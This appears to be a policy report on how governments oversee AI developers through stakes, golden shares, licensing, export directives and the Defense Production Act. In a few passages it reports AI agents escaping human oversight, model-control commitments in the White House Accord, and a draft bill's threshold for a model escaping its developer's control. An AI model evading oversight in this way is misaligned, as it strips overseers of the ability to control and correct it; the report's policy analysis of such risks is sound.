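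Press reports also describe a possible Indian government stake in Sarvam AI, a start-up that the government's IndiaAI Mission chose in 2025 to build a national language model. The mission gave Sarvam subsidised use of thousands of Nvidia chips. Taking shares in return for computing time would be much like converting Intel's grants into shares. But Sarvam is young and depends heavily on the support, so the state could probably ask for more say over it than over OpenAI. The state could also set conditions in the computing contract without owning any shares.

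### What 5 percent of OpenAI would pay

OpenAI's reported value in November 2026 was $1.25 trillion. A 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million US residents, but paying out that full amount would mean selling every share at once. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year, a common rule for funds meant to last, would distribute $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 per person.

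Even the $7 would be hard to pay at first, because OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and has no profits to distribute. The fund would have to sell 4 percent of its shares each year to raise the money. After ten years, a 5 percent stake would shrink to about 3.3 percent.

New funding rounds would also shrink the fund's stake. If OpenAI raised money three times and each round reduced existing holders' share by 10 percent, the stake would fall from 5 percent to 4.5, then to about 4.05 and about 3.6. It would not necessarily lose value, because the company would also receive the new investors' money. If OpenAI sold the new shares at a fair price, the fund would own 4.5 percent of a company worth about $1.39 trillion after the first round, which is still $62.5 billion. But it would have a smaller share of the votes and of any later growth.

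Sanders's plan would raise far more. Half of OpenAI is worth $625 billion, or about $1,840 per resident, and a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per resident. At a 4 percent payout, the whole fund would pay each resident about $820 a year. Those figures assume that share prices hold up after the government takes half of each company. Prices could fall because investors would wonder whether the government would repeat the one-time tax.

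A fund yielding 4 percent a year would need $8.5 trillion to pay every US resident $1,000 annually. If its only assets were 5 percent stakes in AI companies, those companies would have to be worth a combined $170 trillion, far more than the whole US stock market is worth today. A 5 percent stake is therefore a poor way to replace lost wages unless AI makes its owners richer than any industry has so far. Some people in the industry expect that, and for them the stake is a kind of insurance, because its payout would be largest if workers' losses were also largest.

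The comparison with Alaska makes the proposal look slightly better than it is. The Alaska Permanent Fund turns oil money into a broad mix of investments, which protects residents if oil prices fall. A fund that kept its AI shares would concentrate the public's money in one industry. Intel's 29 percent fall in a day shows the risk, and a public fund would be under pressure to explain such losses. It could gradually sell its AI shares and diversify, but it would then give up some of the gains it was set up to share.

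### Vetoes without money

British governments made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when they sold state companies but wanted to keep the power to stop a foreign takeover.

The US government's golden share in US Steel pays no dividends but gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants, moving production abroad or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The administration has already used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The government has had no comparable success as a shareholder in Intel, despite holding a stake worth billions.

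A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over the sale of the company, the transfer of model files abroad, or the release of a model above some level of capability. The veto would work well for rare, easily recognised events but badly for everyday decisions, such as how many people work on safety, because those decisions would not come up for approval.

China uses a related device, the special management share, in its largest internet companies. A state-backed fund usually takes 1 percent of an important subsidiary and gets the right to appoint a director. In April 2021 an entity owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed an official to one of its three board seats. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps. TikTok, which operates outside China,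 is a separate part of the group.

A fund linked to the same regulator took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou in January 2023, and an official joined that board as well. Press reports described a similar 1 percent holding in a Tencent media subsidiary later that year. The size of a stake is a poor measure of state influence in these cases, because a shareholder entitled to only 1 percent of the profits can hold one of three board seats.

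Much less is known about what the directors have decided. ByteDance's state director reportedly had a say over strategy, investment, executive pay and the content of the company's apps, but documented decisions that depended on that director's vote are hard to find. The companies may clear sensitive matters with officials before any vote, or the seats may matter mainly as a source of information, since a director can read board papers and hear about plans early.

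China could also discipline these companies without the shares. It stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's sister company Ant in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, well before the state fund bought into the Guangzhou subsidiary. The shares seem to have given the state a quieter and more regular form of influence in addition to these powers.

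### Why European courts rejected many golden shares

European Union law protects the free movement of capital, so investors from one member state should be able to buy into companies in another. They may offer less for a company, or not bid at all, if a golden share lets a minister block the purchase or overrule the new owners. The European Court of Justice therefore treats most golden shares as restrictions that need a justification.

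In June 2002 the European Court of Justice decided two cases that show when golden shares are lawful. In the first, France had given itself the right to approve any large shareholding in the oil company Elf Aquitaine and to block the sale of certain assets. The court accepted that protecting oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim, but it ruled against France because French law gave investors no indication of when the minister would grant or refuse approval.

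Belgium won its case because the court found that its special shares in two energy companies went no further than necessary to secure the country's energy supply. The shares let a minister oppose the sale of pipelines and some management decisions that threatened national energy policy. The companies did not need permission beforehand, and the minister had to act within a short deadline and give reasons. The companies could also challenge the minister's decision in court.

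Over the next few years the court ruled against special rights in Spain, Britain and the Netherlands, among others. In the British case, the airport operator BAA's rules barred anyone from holding more than 15 percent of the voting shares. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules that any shareholders could have adopted. The court disagreed because the restrictions came from the state.

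In 2007 the court also struck down parts of Germany's Volkswagen law, which capped any shareholder's votes at 20 percent and required a majority of more than 80 percent for major decisions. The state of Lower Saxony could therefore block those decisions with a stake of about 20 percent, while a larger investor got no extra votes. The law also gave the federal government and Lower Saxony seats on the supervisory board. Germany removed the cap and the reserved seats but kept the 80 percent rule, and in 2013 the court accepted that Germany had complied with its judgment.

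A member state could probably hold a golden share in a European AI developer such as France's Mistral if it followed the Belgian model. It would have to name the decisions the share covers, publish the grounds for refusal, set a deadline and allow court review. A general power to act in the national interest would probably fail. Most member states also have laws for screening foreign takeovers, which cover many companies at once and may reduce the need for a special share in each.

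The same conditions would make sense outside Europe. The US Steel veto covers a set list of decisions, but it seems to let the president refuse for almost any reason. If he had a similar veto over an AI developer, it would be hard to tell whether he had refused on safety grounds or because someone in the White House disliked the company's chatbot's answers.

### Whether a stake brings oversight

A public stake does not guarantee that the government can monitor the company, though supporters sometimes suggest it does. In the Intel deal, the US government became the largest shareholder but received no information rights and agreed to vote with the board. An ordinary shareholder in a listed company sees mostly what the company publishes for everyone, which would not tell officials how an AI developer had tested a model or whether it was guarding the model files properly.

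The voting rights from a 5 percent stake would also give a government little influence. A non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint the directors of OpenAI's business since the company restructured in October 2025, so a 5 percent shareholder could not replace them. Even at a company where every share has equal votes, a 5 percent stake can decide only close votes, and those are usually about directors and mergers rather than a particular model.

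Government shareholding can also make oversight harder. A regulator that receives confidential test results may learn that a model is dangerous, or that it is much better than investors think. If the government then bought or sold the company's shares, other investors could accuse it of insider trading. In November, Trump cited a similar concern as a reason for not having taken a stake in Nvidia. Strictly separating the regulator from the fund would help, but then the fund's managers could not use what the regulator knows, and the stake would add nothing to oversight.

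A government could negotiate a stake with more rights, such as the right to appoint a director, see test results, or veto the transfer of model files, and a company that badly needed money might agree. This is probably the best argument for using stakes for oversight, especially where a legislature is too divided to pass a law. But the control would come from these added terms, and the government could get most of them through a purchasing contract or a licence. A stake with weak terms might also do some harm if voters and officials assumed that the government, as an owner, was monitoring the company.

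A government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The government held no stake in either company, but it controlled the licences they needed to make those sales.

### Cronyism, speech and the case for sharing the gains

The R Street Institute objects to every form of public stake in AI companies. It argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians instead of customers. New competitors would suffer because they would lack political connections. It also warns that a government that can keep a steel plant open could put similar pressure on an AI company over what its models tell people about politics.

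The argument about speech seems the more serious one for AI. Political pressure on a steel company has visible results, such as a plant that stays open, but pressure on an AI developer could slightly change how a model answers questions about an election, and users might never notice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar objection to Sanders's plan, warning that it would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

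However, much of R Street's evidence concerns government power in general. One of its main examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated fares and routes and protected American airlines from competition for decades, but owned no airlines. The government put pressure on Intel before it had any shares in the company, and it holds its US Steel veto without a financial stake. A small stake without votes would add to these dangers by giving officials a reason to want one company to succeed, but probably by less than R Street suggests. The objection applies much more strongly to a stake with board seats, as in Sanders's bill.

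One argument for sharing the gains from AI with the public is that governments paid for much of the early research behind it and now support chip factories through grants. Taxpayers lose the money if a subsidised company fails, but shareholders keep most of the gain if it succeeds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this argument for the Intel deal. A simpler argument, based on fairness, is that people who lose their jobs to AI have a reasonable claim to some of the money it earns, regardless of past subsidies.

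R Street would instead rely on broad taxes and general rules, which do not require the government to pick companies. But a tax on profits collects little from a company that is losing money, even if its value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars and its early investors sell at a large gain. Shares give the public a claim on that value from the start. Taxing investors when they sell would capture part of it, though under current US law people who hold their shares until they die can pass them on without anyone paying income tax on the gain.

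## Permission to release a model

The US government had no licensing law for AI when it restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, so it used export law. The European Union and China have laws written specifically for AI, and members of Congress have proposed several.

### The six parts of a licensing regime

A licensing regime needs six parts, and the US rules on medicines have all of them:

1. A threshold, which settles what needs a licence. Every new drug does.
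2. A test. Clinical trials must show that the drug is safe and that it works.
3. A body that decides, in this case the Food and Drug Administration.
4. A deadline. The agency aims to decide ordinary applications within about ten months of accepting them.
5. An appeal. The company can take a refusal to more senior officials and then to court.
6. A sanction. The authorities can seize an unapproved drug and prosecute whoever sells it.

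If a licensing law sets no test for approval, officials can refuse a licence for any reason, and without a deadline they can block a release by never answering. Developers can ignore the licence requirement if the law sets no penalty for releasing a model without one.

The threshold and the test are the hardest parts of a licensing rule to write for AI. A threshold based on the computing used in training is easy to check, and developers know before they start whether they will need a licence. But computing is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less of it. A threshold based on what the model can do tracks danger more closely, but nobody can apply it until the model exists.

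### The executive order of June 2

The US government was already testing unreleased models by agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*). Developers often gave the centre versions with weakened safeguards so that officials could see what the underlying model could do.

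President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

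Because the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, the public may have to wait longer. The government also helps choose those partners. A software company it leaves out gets the model later than its rivals, and may care more about that than the length of the review.

The order sets no test that a model must pass before release and gives officials no power to block a release. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the August 1 deadline for the framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because publishing hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to look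 weak on them. It is harder to see why the procedure itself should be secret, since developers have to follow it.

Early access may also be less voluntary than it looks on paper. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed the government expected it, along with continuous consultation about major launches.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory licence under a different law. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, a more powerful model available only to selected organisations. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign employees working in the United States. The government worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities.

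Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

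Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. It called the weakness narrow and argued that other public models could already do what the government had seen Fable 5 do. It also said that no developer could release a new model if a flaw of that size justified a recall. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair, open process based on technical facts.

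This account comes from the company, which had a great deal of money at stake. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check either side's claim. A published test would have helped, because the two sides could at least have argued about whether Fable 5 met it.

The directive lasted 18 days and ended in stages. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on July 1.

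The June 2 order set a threshold but no sanction. The directive was backed by US export law, and violations can lead to large fines and up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had to comply. But the directive named two models from one company and set no general threshold. Commerce published no test and set no deadline for deciding on a licence. The export statute also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review, which left little chance of an appeal.

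### Whether access to a model is an export

US rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner within the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". For example, an engineer in California who gives secret chip designs to a French colleague there would be treated as exporting them to France.

People who use Fable 5 send it questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such use counts as a release, because the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not reveal it. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power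 over some remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce now lacks that power.

Commerce could argue that giving access to a model is equivalent to releasing it because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports don't cover ordinary finished software, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

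The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This looks more promising for the government because users do receive the answers. But it would justify blocking only certain kinds of answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole.

The two provisions Commerce cited raise a separate problem. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some support for that risk, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person in the world. The provision seems hard to apply to a Canadian programmer at a legal software company,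 for example.

That programmer's employer, Legion, sued the US government on June 23 because its developers in Canada had lost the model they were working with. The US start-up, which makes tools for litigators, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

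No court decided whether access is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again. If the government withdraws each directive after two or three weeks, it might never face a ruling. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could instead publish a general control, with technical limits that apply to every developer. That would supply the missing threshold but would not settle whether access is an export.

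### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, first released it only to a few partners that it had told officials about. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it expected a wider release within weeks. It was also working with the government on a process for later models.

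No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight and could reasonably expect similar treatment if it refused. A request like this can work as a licence with none of the six parts written down. It is even harder to contest than the directive, because a customer who has to wait for the model has no government decision to challenge in court.

The staged release had one advantage over the directive: nobody lost a tool they already relied on. Legion had built its work around Fable 5, while companies waiting for GPT-5.6 could carry on with what they had. A government that restricts a model will usually do less damage by acting before the release.

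### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
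- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the group had also agreed on a way to ensure the companies carry out the Accord. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super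 Intelligence Force’?* noted that nothing published by early October gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the group met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

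The auditors will start up to a month before the minimum standards exist. The companies also choose the auditor, as is normal in financial auditing, but there the law specifies how to draw up accounts, requires listed companies to publish them and punishes false ones. An auditor who finds that a model is dangerous can tell the board committee, but the Accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop its release.

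A promise with dates is still better than one without, because anyone can check in January whether six companies have hired auditors. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, argues that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If so, auditors will need deep access to the companies' systems, and the companies can decide how much to give. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could get them into trouble under competition law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

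### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act does not make developers ask permission before they release a general-purpose model. It sets duties and lets the European Commission step in when a developer fails to meet them. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to meet the duties for models that were on the market before the duties began.

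The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model that it considers equally risky. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Several of the largest developers have also signed a code of practice, under which they send the Commission a safety report at about the time a model goes on the market, but Meta refused to sign it.

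If the European Commission suspects a serious risk, it can demand documents and test the model. It can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the market. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and it had apparently not yet forced any model off the market. An earlier case in Italy suggests how a European regulator might behave. In March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority published its order and then a list of the changes it wanted. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service after about four weeks. The interruption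 lasted longer than the Fable 5 episode, but OpenAI and its customers knew what the company had to change.

### Security assessment and registration in China

China comes closest to requiring permission. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials apply this broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. Research and companies' internal tools are exempt. An app built on another company's approved model goes through a simpler registration.

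The assessment mostly tests what the model says. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with threats to the political system and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set of sensitive questions that it should answer. A model could meet all these standards and still be very good at helping someone attack a power grid.

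Baidu and several other companies opened chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023 after the first approvals, and the regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The approval process has therefore not stopped Chinese companies from releasing many models, though that total does not count the services that companies changed, delayed or never submitted.

The deadline is the weak point of the procedure. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that an application for AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba was stuck at the regulator because of the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials used a safety procedure as a bargaining tool without having to refuse the application. The Cairo Review describes filing and registration as one of many tools, alongside procurement, data rules and informal guidance, so a Chinese developer would probably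 have to respect officials' wishes even if neither were required.

The table compares the regimes part by part.

| Part | June 2 order | Fable directive | White House Accord | EU AI Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Classified cyber benchmark | Two named models | Signatories' frontier models | 10²⁵ calculations, or Commission decision | Public services that could sway opinion |
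| Test | None for release | None published | Companies' own standards | Developer's risk assessment, which the Commission can check | Mostly the content of answers |
| Who decides on release | Developer | Commerce Department | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can withdraw | Cyberspace Administration |
| Deadline | 30 days' access at most | None | Dates for audits only | None, as no approval is needed | No reliable one |
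| Appeal | No right to one | Very limited | None | EU courts | Little practical use |
| Sanction | None | Fines and prison | None | Fines and withdrawal | Fines and suspension of the service |

### The case for a licensing law

Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early case for this kind of regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why punishing harm afterwards, the usual approach, may come too late: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once they have it, and copies of the model or its methods spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to the government, and an authority to enforce both. They treated licences as a possible addition for the riskiest models, and warned that companies might capture the regulator. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency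 a few months earlier, but Congress did not create one.

Events in 2026 have made the first reason look stronger. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and wanted checks both before companies use a model internally and before they sell it. A permit that applies only at release would not cover internal use.

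*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier models that were in Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has changed a good deal since July. Its sponsors then presented it as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place.

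Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. It would require developers to test their models and submit to regular outside reviews, but not to get approval before releasing them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near risk of causing over $1 billion of damage or of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

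The government would have struggled to meet that test, based on what is publicly known about Fable 5. Anthropic clearly had a reason to propose it, and $1 billion is a high threshold. But the draft fills two gaps that mattered in June by stating a ground for blocking a model and having a judge hear both sides.

None of these bills has become law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could pass a bill in the House but would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding his veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. For now the binding rules in the United States come from states such as California, which requires large developers to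 publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois will add annual audits in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing worry that it would entrench the companies that already lead. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million for each model, they would take up 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Large companies can also afford to lobby over the rules, and may support strict ones because smaller rivals will find them harder to meet.

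The usual response to concerns about cost is to exempt small developers. The framework behind Anthropic's bill, as Baker Botts describes it, covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, also adjusts its requirements to the developer's size. Such exemptions solve most of the cost problem, but a smaller company might still build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. A threshold based on the model's abilities would cover that company, but it would also bring back some of the cost.

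A US licence also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model online. The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's control over releases makes openly available models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. The Fable 5 shutdown gave customers good reason to fear losing access to American models, so a licensing law would need to be predictable enough to keep that fear from driving them away.

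### Would officials abuse the power?

The objection about discretion seems more serious. An official who can refuse a licence can use that power to punish a company for its politics or to extract concessions unrelated to safety. When the directive arrived, some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company by designating it a supply-chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling concerned another department's decision, so it does not show why Commerce acted, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

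Supporters of licensing can answer that officials already have this power and use it without a published test, a deadline or a proper appeal, and that a good statute would limit them. This is a strong reply to people who prefer the present arrangement, but a weaker one to those who would abolish the power. Unless Congress also barred Commerce from using its existing power under export law in this way, a company could win its licence and still receive a letter like the one of June 12.

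Even honest officials may be too cautious. The public will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they delay a safe one. A rule that treats silence as approval after, say, 30 days would reduce delays, though officials in doubt might then refuse on the last day.

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can release a model unless the government convinces a judge to stop it. That default works reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off in hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It does not work for a model whose files anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. The case for requiring advance approval is therefore much stronger for powerful models that a developer plans to publish in full than for those it keeps on its own servers.

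## Government purchasing and compulsion

Governments also influence AI developers by buying from them. A contract can require things that no law requires, such as extra security tests, a copy of the model on government servers, or permission to use it for particular purposes. A developer can refuse the terms, so governments have the most influence over companies that need the money or want the reputation that comes with a government customer.

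Classified work also requires a security clearance. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By August 2025, the company had a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and a deal to supply its model, Claude, to all three branches of government. Because vetting is slow, an agency that drops a cleared supplier may wait a long time for another, and a developer loses years of work if it loses its clearance.

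A government that is unhappy with a supplier can end its contract, exclude it from future tenders, or tell other contractors to stop using its products. In Anthropic's case, the last of these threatened far more money than the company's own contract, which paid at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that estimate for a lawsuit, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the measures.

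### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The Defense Production Act lets the US government make a company accept an order. The Act originally had seven titles, but four lapsed in 1953, including one that let the president requisition property. Congress has to renew most of the rest every few years.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets an agency mark a contract as "rated". The company must fill a rated order before its unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Act protects the company from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this protection to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War, and held that it covered delays even when officials had only asked informally for priority.

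With a rated order, the Pentagon could require a developer to serve it first when computing power is short. A cloud company that received such an order might have to reserve thousands of chips for a military project. Title I of the Defense Production Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities directly. These uses seem fairly safe legally, because they resemble what the government already does with steel and aircraft parts.

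Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, grants and promises to buy their products. In March 2023 President Biden approved its use for circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. The government can use these incentives to get a factory built sooner, but no company has to accept them.

Title VII lets officials gather information by requiring reports, inspecting records and issuing subpoenas. It also gives companies some protection from competition law when they make joint plans that the government has approved for national defence. That might protect the companies that signed the White House Accord when they set joint standards.

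### Can the Act compel a changed product?

The Pentagon would have the best legal case if it ordered the model Anthropic already sells, on Anthropic's usual terms, ahead of other customers.

An order for the same model without Anthropic's usage policy would be harder to defend. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, and a usage policy looks like one of those terms. But the department can order the company to accept anyway. The government could also argue that the Defense Production Act would be useless if suppliers could escape it by writing restrictive terms.

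An order requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be the most legally doubtful. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. However, the Act also lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order ventilators from General Motors, which had never made them. But GM was already preparing to build ventilators with another company, so nobody found out whether the Act could force an unwilling carmaker to make them.

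Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to change what a model will say is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. No court has decided these questions for an AI model.

A company that disobeys a rated order risks a fine of up to $10,000, its managers risk a year in prison, and a judge can order it to comply. But even if the government won, officials could not easily tell whether reluctant engineers had retrained the model as well as they could.

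### The 2023 reporting order

The clearest use of the Defense Production Act on AI developers so far has been President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used Title VII of the Act to require companies to report their training plans, safety-test results, details of large computing clusters, and how they protected model weights from theft. The order covered companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences.

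Critics argued that Congress intended the power for surveying defence industries, not for supervising a mostly civilian technology. The government could reply that the Act defines national defence broadly, and that officials cannot plan for military uses of AI without knowing what exists.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. A later president could bring the reports back without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

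### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause gives the buyer something close to Grossman and Hart's residual rights, because the Pentagon may use the model in any way the law does not forbid.

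Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic also argued that limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not protect Americans enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

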